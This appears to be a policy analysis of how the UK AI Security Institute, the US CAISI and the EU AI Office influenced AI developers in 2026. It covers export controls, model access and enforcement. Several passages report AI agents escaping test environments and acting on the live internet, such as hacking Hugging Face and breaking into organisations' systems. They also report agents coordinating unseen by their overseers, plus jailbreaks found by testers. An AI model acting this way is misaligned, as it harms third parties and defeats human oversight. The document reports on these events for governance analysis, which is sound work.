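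AISI's work has not yet changed British law. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that, after AISI documented incidents in which AI agents had exceeded the limits of their tests, Narayan defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out legislation. Leaving that option open is a very small change, and Narayan was also facing questions about incidents at the companies themselves.

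### AISI's letter to the prime minister

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read parts of a letter from AISI's directors aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair parliamentary committees. The letter was dated the previous day (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The directors warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this trend was accelerating. They were "highly uncertain" but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also wrote that no reliable evidence showed current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

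Burnham told the committee that AI safety would be at the top of the agenda when Britain led the G20 in 2027. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* lists four aims for an international agreement:

- AI should do what people want, and users should be able to tell it when it has gone wrong.
- Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
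- The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

The Associated Press (2026) reported that he hopes leaders will sign a "Manchester compact" at their November 2027 summit. He also announced a new Cabinet committee on AI.

There is strong evidence that the letter affected Burnham's testimony, because he read it aloud, but only weak evidence that it caused the G20 plan. Officials had probably spent more than a day preparing a four-part international proposal and a new Cabinet committee. Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, before the date on the letter. In the previous week, a cyberattack had disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham told the MPs that the attackers had used AI tools. He said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months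 combined.

AISI may deserve more credit for the change in Burnham's views over several months. Shortly before Burnham became prime minister, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that AI was not a priority for him. Burnham admitted to the committee that he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister to the Cabinet, and he praised Narayan for improving everyone's understanding of the subject. Narayan and AISI have both been in the Cabinet Office since the summer, so AISI's findings could have reached the prime minister through Narayan long before the letter.

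That would be a larger influence than a quotation in a committee room, but the public evidence for it is weak. Narayan had other sources of advice, and the events of the summer and autumn would have worried most prime ministers. Drafts of the G20 plan from before and after 29 November would be much better evidence than the speech. AISI also has an interest in the outcome, because a system of independent checks could give institutes like it more work and authority.

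### Other countries' institutes and shared tools

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count bodies similar to AISI in ten other countries, including France and Japan, and write that Britain often helped to set them up. In May 2024, for example, six months before the Canadian institute began work, AISI announced a partnership with it that provided for staff exchanges. The evidence that AISI influenced these governments is moderate. British help probably made some institutes start sooner or work in similar ways, but governments were also reacting to the same advances in AI. The US institute began in the same month as AISI, so it could not have copied a proven model.

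National institutes cooperate through a group now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute published the network's account of what its members agreed on about evaluations and which questions remained open. Shared methods could make it harder for a developer to dismiss one country's results as the product of an unusual test, but agreement among testers doesn't by itself change safeguards or laws.

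AISI also provided the secretariat for the first International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) included representatives of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The panel gave only technical feedback, and neither the panel nor the report endorses any particular policy.

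Governments can still use the report to justify their decisions. In its February 2025 statement to Parliament about AISI's new name, the UK government cited the report's warning that harm could come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them. This is weak evidence of influence, because AISI had helped to produce the report and ministers may have already decided to keep that risk in AISI's remit.

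The evidence is stronger for Inspect, a free software library that AISI released in May 2024 for testing what models can do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the US. Its use is voluntary, and evaluators who use it are clearly working differently because of AISI.

Without Inspect, those evaluators would probably have written their own software or used another tool, and many would have tested the same models. Inspect's main benefits are likely to be lower costs and results that are easier to compare. If two institutes run the same test in Inspect and get different scores, they can at least rule out differences in the basic code as the cause. But they also share the software's faults, so a scoring error in a widely used test could mislead several governments at once.

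## What happened in 2026 when access or independence was withdrawn

Most of what AISI and CAISI achieved through testing depended on cooperation that others could withdraw, and in 2026 the White House withdrew some of it. In June it told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, and by the autumn it was taking closer control of the centre's staff. In September it asked two American developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. The institutes' written mandates hardly changed in these months, so any change in their influence must have had another cause.

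### The June export controls

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied even inside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that Anthropic was switching off both models for everyone. The company later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

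The letter relied on existing law. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* traces it to a 2018 act on emerging technologies and to a regulation that lets the department tell a single company that it needs a licence. The regulation is meant for items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China. CAISI has no role in exercising either power. The department had never treated access to an AI model as an export.

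Evidence from Amazon prompted the decision. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a researcher at Amazon had found a jailbreak in Fable 5, and that Amazon's chief executive passed the information to officials. Anthropic considered the jailbreak trivial, saying that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that it had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

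Anthropic added that the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse. A peer's claim that AISI had bypassed the safeguards need not contradict this, because a narrower jailbreak would not count as universal. If Anthropic was right, officials already had considerable evidence from testers when they acted on one report from Amazon.

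CAISI had apparently tested one of the models only days earlier. Nobody outside the government knows what it found, so officials may have ignored reassuring results, or the results may have been alarming but unnecessary to the decision. Either way, a chief executive was willing to call senior officials about the Amazon report, an advantage that CAISI's work seems to have lacked.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the letter. Transformer credits Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles with pressing the department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. So CAISI does not appear to have been decisive in ending the controls either.

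### The request to limit GPT-5.6

The White House's science office and its Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cybersecurity policy, asked, rather than ordered, OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model".

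CAISI may have had some part in the approval. Altman spoke to Lutnick on 24 June, and a source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. CAISI is in Lutnick's department and exists to test models, so leaving it out would be odd. But if several agencies had to approve the model, CAISI's approval alone could not have released it, and there is no public sign that doubts at CAISI delayed the release.

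The request came less than two weeks after Anthropic had switched off its best models. Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the shutdown, so fear may not have been the main reason it agreed. Still, OpenAI could now see what a refusal might lead to. This fits Braithwaite's pyramid, in which persuasion works better when a severe sanction is believable. But the persuasion came from White House offices, and CAISI gained little from it.

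### CAISI stops publishing

A month earlier, CAISI had seemed to be gaining importance. When it announced its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May, a spokesperson said it had also updated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The White House then had the announcement taken down.

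According to a Wall Street Journal report of 10 June, carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. Some in the administration were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

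Security might justify keeping some assessments private, but the stated reason for the pause was that the order was still being put into effect. The White House finished the testing framework in August. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that CAISI had still not resumed publishing its research in November, so waiting for the framework could not have been the whole explanation by then.

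The halt was also incomplete. NIST's website still has CAISI's draft guide on measuring uplift and its assessment of GLM-5.2, which came out after the Journal reported the instruction. CAISI kept testing frontier models and working with other agencies.

OpenAI's system cards stopped mentioning CAISI between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, which may have hurt the centre's reputation somewhat, although its findings could still have reached the company privately. OpenAI wanted a stronger CAISI. It discussed the centre's future with administration officials and published a proposal to give it more money and responsibility. That suggests CAISI had earned some respect as a tester, but not that it was a demanding one. A developer might reasonably prefer technical staff it has known for years to security officials who could delay a launch.

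### Closer to the White House

Chris Fall, who had replaced Collin Burns as CAISI's director, resigned on 20 July after three months in the job. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department did not say why but promised a new director in the coming weeks. More than three months later, the centre still had only an acting director.

Meanwhile, the White House was becoming more involved in running CAISI. According to CNA, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, in about April to help manage it. The three senior CAISI officials due to move to the White House would report to them. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The request that other staff report informally to a White House office became public in November.

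CAISI seems to have had trouble getting its findings to the people who made the June decisions, which strengthens the case for this arrangement. An evaluator who works for Cairncross could tell him that a jailbreak is trivial before he asks for a model to be restricted.

However, the reported dates count somewhat against this view. If Lutnick brought in Cairncross and Kratsios in April, the White House had been helping to manage CAISI for about two months before the export controls, yet CAISI still had only a marginal role in them. The October plan might work better because it would move CAISI's leaders into the White House, which goes further than inviting White House officials to help manage the agency. A restriction on a model, or a decision not to impose one, would be a good sign if it followed a specific CAISI finding. Even then, much of the influence might belong to the three officials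 who moved and not to the staff who stayed at CAISI.

There is no public evidence that the White House has altered or muted CAISI's findings, as critics feared it would. But a tester who reports to political staff may soften the wording without being asked, and outsiders can't check that wording against the results when CAISI doesn't publish them. AISI is also close to its government, but it publishes much of its work, so outsiders have some chance of noticing if its conclusions stop matching its test results.

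### What else weakened CAISI

CAISI's decline had other causes besides its loss of independence. New models had become good enough at cyberattacks that security agencies wanted control of the testing, and those agencies had more staff, more money and better access to the president. The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who had led White House AI policy, both stepped down in 2026, and in October Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating that policy. As a small civilian testing centre, CAISI might have lost influence even if nobody had interfered with its publications or management.

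The episode counts against the theory that a good reputation protects an agency. CAISI had respected staff and the support of a leading developer, and members of Congress asked why it had stopped publishing, but the White House had not changed its mind by November. CAISI's admirers, like those of the Office of Technology Assessment, were mostly specialists.

A statute from Congress requiring CAISI to publish its unclassified assessments might have helped. To withhold one, officials would have had to classify the results, find an exemption or break the law, all of which are harder than giving an instruction. A fixed term for the director would have helped less, since Fall resigned.

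A law that only made CAISI permanent would not have changed the June decisions either. The Commerce Department's export powers come from other legislation, and it could have used them without consulting CAISI. A duty to obtain CAISI's technical assessment first would have given the decision-makers an expert view, although they could still have rejected it. Anthropic suggested a statutory process for blocking unsafe models that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Informal reporting is the hardest to prevent by law, because White House officials can phone staff without needing any legal power to do so.

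### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1 from AISI

AISI's access had looked secure at the start of the summer. According to Hansard, a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had access to both Mythos and Fable before their release. By then, the export controls were affecting Britain along with every other foreign country. The government sought an exemption, but a source quoted in City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* saw "zero chance" of one. By late July, AISI was testing versions of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol that were not on general sale.

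On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, only to certain American organisations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before the launch, although comparable American organisations reportedly did. It was the first major model that a developer had kept from the institute before release, according to the Financial Times, as summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public reason for excluding AISI, but said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones.

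In his September letter to Parliament, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's newest restricted model. Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model, so the exclusion was not aimed at AISI in particular. De Zoete pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, which came out two days after Mythos 5.1.

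| Model | Date | What is public about AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Released in June | AISI had both before release |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Released on 1 September | No access before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | Released on 3 September | AISI tested it before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Released on 22 September | Not confirmed |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Under evaluation by 12 October | The minister confirmed the tests |

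### The White House request and its reversal

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from Cairncross's office. A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. The official also gave a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

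The official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, unless American testers had seen the model first, which is possible. The request concerned who tested first and did not rule out British tests. But an institute that has to wait may get the model only after its launch, when people are already using a model with the flaws it finds.

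The request was also part of a wider change in which the administration had spent the summer setting up its own security review for new models. In August, CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the most restricted models, a choice developers had previously made. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

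LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents the exclusion from Mythos 5.1 as a result of the request. That may be right, because officials could have made the request privately before the model's release. But the press first reported the request more than three weeks after the release, and nobody has published its date. Anthropic may instead have acted on its own, perhaps because it expected the White House to object.

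The timing was embarrassing for Britain. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had met Trump in New York on 22 September and, during the same visit, proposed that AISI play a leading part in global AI safety. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme". After a British official confirmed Politico's report on 25 September, the government avoided criticising Washington. Business Standard reported that officials played down the effect and stressed that AISI was still working closely with the US government and both companies.

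On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed the next day that AISI was testing the latest models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the loss of access at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the actual restriction may have been longer or shorter. The figure also leaves out Mythos 5.1, which had been on the market for 40 days by 11 October.

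The Telegraph attributed the reversal to Narayan's lobbying. According to NDTV Profit, Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III in his speech, saying that ministers had been able to talk to technology executives there. Both explanations make the British side look good, and neither rules out changes in Washington as a cause. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* noted that Trump's new AI task force had said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, so the administration may have been growing more willing to accept outside checks in general. American agencies may also have finished testing some of the September models.

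Narayan named only one of the models that AISI was testing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported request had named OpenAI and Anthropic, so the testing of a Google model is weak evidence that those two companies had resumed sharing. He told reporters he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest generation, though he would not call the access permanent.

### How much influence AISI lost

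The short interruption did not stop the AI Security Institute (AISI) from working on models it already had. It published its findings on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, four days after the Politico report. The loss would have been greatest for models that developers launched without showing them to AISI. AISI's testers had found universal jailbreaks in every round of work on GPT-5.6, so they might well have found some in those models too. Nobody can say how many, or whether the developers' other testers caught the same ones.

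AISI had access to Mythos 5 before release but not to Mythos 5.1. Comparing the two shows little about the effect of AISI's testing, because Mythos's looser safeguards leave less for an outside tester to strengthen. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 would be a better comparison, but the reports about AISI's exclusion concern only Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had also added new security safeguards to Fable 5.1, which could make it safer regardless of who tested it.

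AISI's conduct may have affected the American decision. On 28 July it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an AI agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that Mythos 5 was responsible for most of these actions. An American official could reasonably have hesitated to send a stronger model to the same laboratory. AISI announced security changes to its evaluations on 1 October, ten days before the reported reversal. But American officials did not publicly cite the incident, and the developers had let agents escape from their own tests too.

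AISI's standing with its own government seems to have survived. Ministers took up its case with Washington, and by the end of November the prime minister was reading its directors' warning to MPs. This supports the theory that a reputation can sustain an agency for a while after it loses access. But Burnham also wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" on AI and needed an institute with access to the best models, so he might have fought for AISI's access even if he had paid little attention to its findings.

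The developers' behaviour is better evidence for the importance of threats. AISI had spent almost three years building relationships with them and finding flaws that they wanted to fix. Anthropic still appears to have gone along with a request from the White House, which could point to what had happened to Fable and Mythos in June. However useful its test results were, AISI could not protect a developer from an export control. Aghion and Tirole's model covers the effect of losing access, but it does not explain why a third party could take it away.

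Commentators disagreed about what this meant for AISI's future. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, called any British strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thought AISI's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 was bad for safety generally, because AISI had more capacity than CAISI. The October reversal makes McBride's forecast look less certain, but it depended on a decision in Washington, which broadly fits his argument.

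### What a British law could have changed

Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued after the Mythos 5.1 episode that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law could have given AISI a right to demand access, but it is less clear whether developers would have complied.

The most natural law would require a test before a company could offer a model in Britain. It would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. The developer of a model on general sale would have had to choose between obeying the White House and launching in Britain on time. If Britain brought in 4% of a developer's revenue, a three-week delay there would lose it at most about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Defying the White House could lead to something like the June controls,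 which took Fable 5 away from customers everywhere for 19 days. Most companies would delay the British launch, so AISI would still be waiting for the model.

A law would be more useful against an informal request than against an order. A developer that wanted to keep working with AISI could tell the White House that it had a legal duty to do so, and American officials would then have to drop the request or impose a formal licence requirement. They might hesitate to impose one on a close ally, but they had already done so once in 2026, and the British plea for an exemption apparently failed.

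Britain would suffer much of the harm from such a dispute. Its companies would get new models later than their competitors, which could delay them in finding weaknesses in their own systems, and the United States could retaliate against the government in trade or intelligence. A statute could make it harder for a developer to withdraw AISI's access, but it could not give Britain control over technology that American companies build under American law.

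The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but it did not get Mythos 5.1 either. The EU AI Act gives powers of access to the Commission and the AI Office, not to ENISA, so ENISA's experience is not a test of the Act.

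## How the EU AI Office has used its legal powers

The EU AI Office is the most useful comparison for AISI and CAISI because it has powers they lack to demand information and order changes. By early December 2026 it had used only the mildest of these, sending formal requests for information. There was no public record of it evaluating a model under the EU AI Act or ordering a change, and the Commission had not fined anyone. The Office's clearest achievement, a code of practice that most leading developers signed, came a year before it could enforce anything.

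### The code of practice

The Act describes model developers' duties in broad terms. For instance, it requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but doesn't say how much testing is enough. The code fills in some of the detail. The office consulted companies, rightsholders and civil society groups between July and September 2024. According to a presentation by the AI Office (2025), the code's independent chairs drew on about 430 responses when they wrote the first draft.

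The final code came out on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties took effect. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of the most advanced models.

Signing the code is voluntary and does not exempt a company from the law. Signatories have a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, while other companies have to convince the office that their own methods meet the same duties. In a July 2025 text carried by EUbusiness, the Commission promised that the office would work closely with developers in the first year, particularly those that had adopted the code.

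Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. In 2025 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* noted that Meta refused to sign any of it. The office still has the same legal authority over Meta as over the others.

The code is a good example of convening, though it is backed by law. It resembles the Bank of England's voluntary scheme of 1974, which kept going because legislation had been promised. The signatures alone are weak evidence that companies changed their practices, because several signatories had already published their own safety frameworks.

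Developers also keep a lot of control over what compliance means. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that the office is enforcing rules using definitions it has little power over. For example, a developer might set its own threshold for when a model counts as dangerous, then report that its new model falls below it. The office could check the report without ever examining the threshold. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, including when a developer stops testing. Developers could still choose as they liked, but outsiders would see that they had made a choice.

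### A year of duties without fines

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports that in the year before enforcement began, the office collected information and held "technical compliance dialogues" about how developers handle systemic risks. It calls these dialogues a "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, found the office very cooperative in this period.

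The Commission does not name any safeguard that a developer changed because of a dialogue, so its account is about as hard to assess as CAISI's claim to have driven product improvements.

The evidence about incidents is better. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Two days before the enforcement powers took effect, EU officials told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission before going public (Foo, 2026). So the office was getting sensitive information before it could punish companies for withholding it. But the companies already had a legal duty to report serious incidents and knew that fines would soon be possible, and without these pressures they might not have warned the Commission.

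### The first formal requests

The office had set up a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies by the time its powers took effect on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A panel of 60 independent experts supports its enforcement work. Both could help the office learn what developers haven't volunteered.

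The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Some lawyers give the date as 29 August, but that cannot be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests from the office. In the first, the office asked developers of advanced models about security, their use of outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues. The office asked them for those summaries and for details of how they comply with copyright law. This second set closely follows Braithwaite's pyramid, since the office moved to formal requests when companies did not take part in informal dialogue.

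Mondaq describes the office's requests to model developers as legally binding, although the documents are titled "Simple request for information". A company may decline a "simple" request under the Act's separate rules for AI systems. By early November all the companies had answered the safety questions, according to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. A voluntary institute can't count on every company replying. Outsiders have not seen the replies, however, and some may contain little information.

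### Questions about the escaped agents

The Commission's language became much tougher in September. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier, asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, said it was "high time" for developers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) noted that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. Almost three months later, the Commission had not ordered a recall.

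On 6 November the office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, which incidents had occurred in Europe and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The office may have approached OpenAI and Anthropic earlier. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a mid-October Euronews report that the office had already asked both companies about the incidents because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

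Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she adds that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. The legal power to request information is of limited use in that situation, because a company cannot hand over facts it does not have. OpenAI's agents, for example, had coordinated on message boards for months before anyone noticed.

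It is also disputed whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that legal experts were questioning how far the office's powers extend. But Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use. A developer whose agents can leave a test environment and attack another company has arguably failed to do that. The exemption also seems less likely to apply if the model was already on the market when the company tested it again.

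Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month, though the decision could slip to January. Its unnamed sources said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which is close to the argument from Article 55. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

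### Access to the leading models

In May 2026, while Anthropic was still withholding its first Mythos model from EU bodies, Regnier promised that the Commission would get access "if needed" once its powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. OpenAI had offered access to its own cyber model without being pressed.

Anthropic proposed giving access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, later that month. Months of talks followed about the type and scope of that access. One issue, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, was how much Anthropic could see of European systems while ENISA used the model. The US government also had to approve the access. It had at first opposed sharing Mythos with foreign governments, as StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*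 reported, and its June export controls complicated the talks further.

| Model | AISI | EU bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April | Evaluated it before release | ENISA still negotiating in late spring |
| Claude Mythos 5, released in June | Access before release | ENISA testing it by 10 September |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September | No access before release | ENISA did not get it |
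| GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September | Tested it before release | ENISA had it within about a week |

AISI saw three of these models before release, although it had no legal right to access any of them. As far as is publicly known, no EU body saw any of the models that early.

The August powers may have helped ENISA a little, since the Commission confirmed the agency's access to Mythos 5 less than six weeks after they took effect. But Anthropic had made its offer before then, and the US government had relaxed its controls in the meantime. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* noted that 30 members of the European Parliament had also pressed for access, and that the Commission had not said whether pressure made the difference. OpenAI was much quicker to provide access under the same law, so the choices of the developer and the US government probably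 mattered more than the Act.

Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, and there is no sign that the Commission used its power under Article 92 to demand access to a model. It may not have been ready to do so. In September it was still building secure environments for testing advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The power also might not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because the Act covers models that a company places on the European market.

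### Too few evaluators

Virkkunen told the European Parliament that more than 40 of the office's more than 140 staff worked in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people in late July. By either count, the EU had well under half as many technical staff for this work as AISI, and its team also had to prepare legal cases.

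The AI Office may be slow to gain staff. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the office's two enforcement units have 71 people and that about 40 more posts should become available during 2027. If these are largely the 38 posts that the EU announced in July, few of the new staff can have worked on the autumn's requests. According to Christoph, a report by Pour Demain, a European AI policy group, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

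Pay is one reason for the shortage. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the office advertised salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at leading developers can earn more than $1 million. Low taxes for EU officials narrow the gap only slightly.

A shortage of testers could plausibly explain the missing evaluations, which need specialists and weeks of work. It is a less convincing explanation for the lack of binding orders on training-data summaries, because a few lawyers could establish that a company has published nothing.

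### Pressure from Washington

The AI Office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy. The Commission both decides on fines and negotiates the EU's trade agreements, so commissioners considering a penalty for OpenAI may have to think about American tariffs on European cars. A separate regulator could more easily ignore those tariffs.

President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that the US administration might treat enforcement of the Act as an attack on American commercial interests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a September report in the New York Times, which found that commissioners had not yet decided whether to step up AI regulation, partly because of the possible economic and geopolitical damage.

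However, the evidence that the US government has held back enforcement of the AI Act is weak. The Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, in July 2026, so it was evidently still willing to punish a large American company only weeks before its AI powers began. American pressure could have affected the timing of the AI cases or the Commission's choice of which to pursue, but no official has said so publicly and no public document shows it.

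### How quickly to expect results

Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In November, three policy groups, joined by researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, sent EU leaders an open letter. They called for the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to check developers' declarations, such as how much computing power they used.

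Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, has nearly the opposite concern. She told Dagens PS that headlines should not steer enforcement, and that the Commission should not spend all its resources on cybersecurity and loss of control. When asked what comes next, Virkkunen says that requests for information always come first and that investigations can follow.

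Precedent supports Virkkunen on the pace of enforcement. The largest online platforms had to comply with the EU's Digital Services Act from late August 2023. The Commission opened its first formal proceedings under that law, against X, in December 2023, and issued its first fine when it fined X €120 million in December 2025. If the AI Act follows a similar timetable, proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would begin about now and a fine would not come before late 2028. The absence of fines after four months is therefore almost no evidence of whether the Commission is willing to impose them.

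The lack of evaluations is more worrying, because an evaluation loses much of its value within months. By the time ENISA had access to Mythos 5, Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1. A two-year legal process could still punish a developer for poor controls, but it would be far too slow to get a flaw fixed before launch. AISI has done this without any legal powers.

Formal proceedings would test the office's influence better than its requests have. OpenAI and Anthropic have their own reasons to improve their test environments after such embarrassing incidents, so improvements alone would be poor evidence of the office's influence. A binding commitment to something the companies had resisted, such as giving the office complete logs after every escape, would be much stronger evidence.

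## Who can hold informal influence to account

If the European Commission fines a developer under the AI Act, the developer can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel the fine, and the Commission has to defend its reasons. If AISI privately persuades the same developer to tighten a filter, there is no decision to challenge in court, and outsiders may never learn that AISI was involved, even though its advice could change the product more than the fine would.

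In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as an agency and a parliament. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Private advice can fall outside every part of this definition. Suppose AISI advises a developer to block requests for working attack code, and the new filter also blocks a hospital's security team checking its own network. AISI has no duty to explain its advice to the hospital. MPs could question AISI's director about the advice, but only if they knew about it. Even if they thought it was bad, they would have no AISI decision to overturn, because the developer chose to add the filter. Ministers could cut AISI's budget or replace its director, but that would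 not help the hospital.

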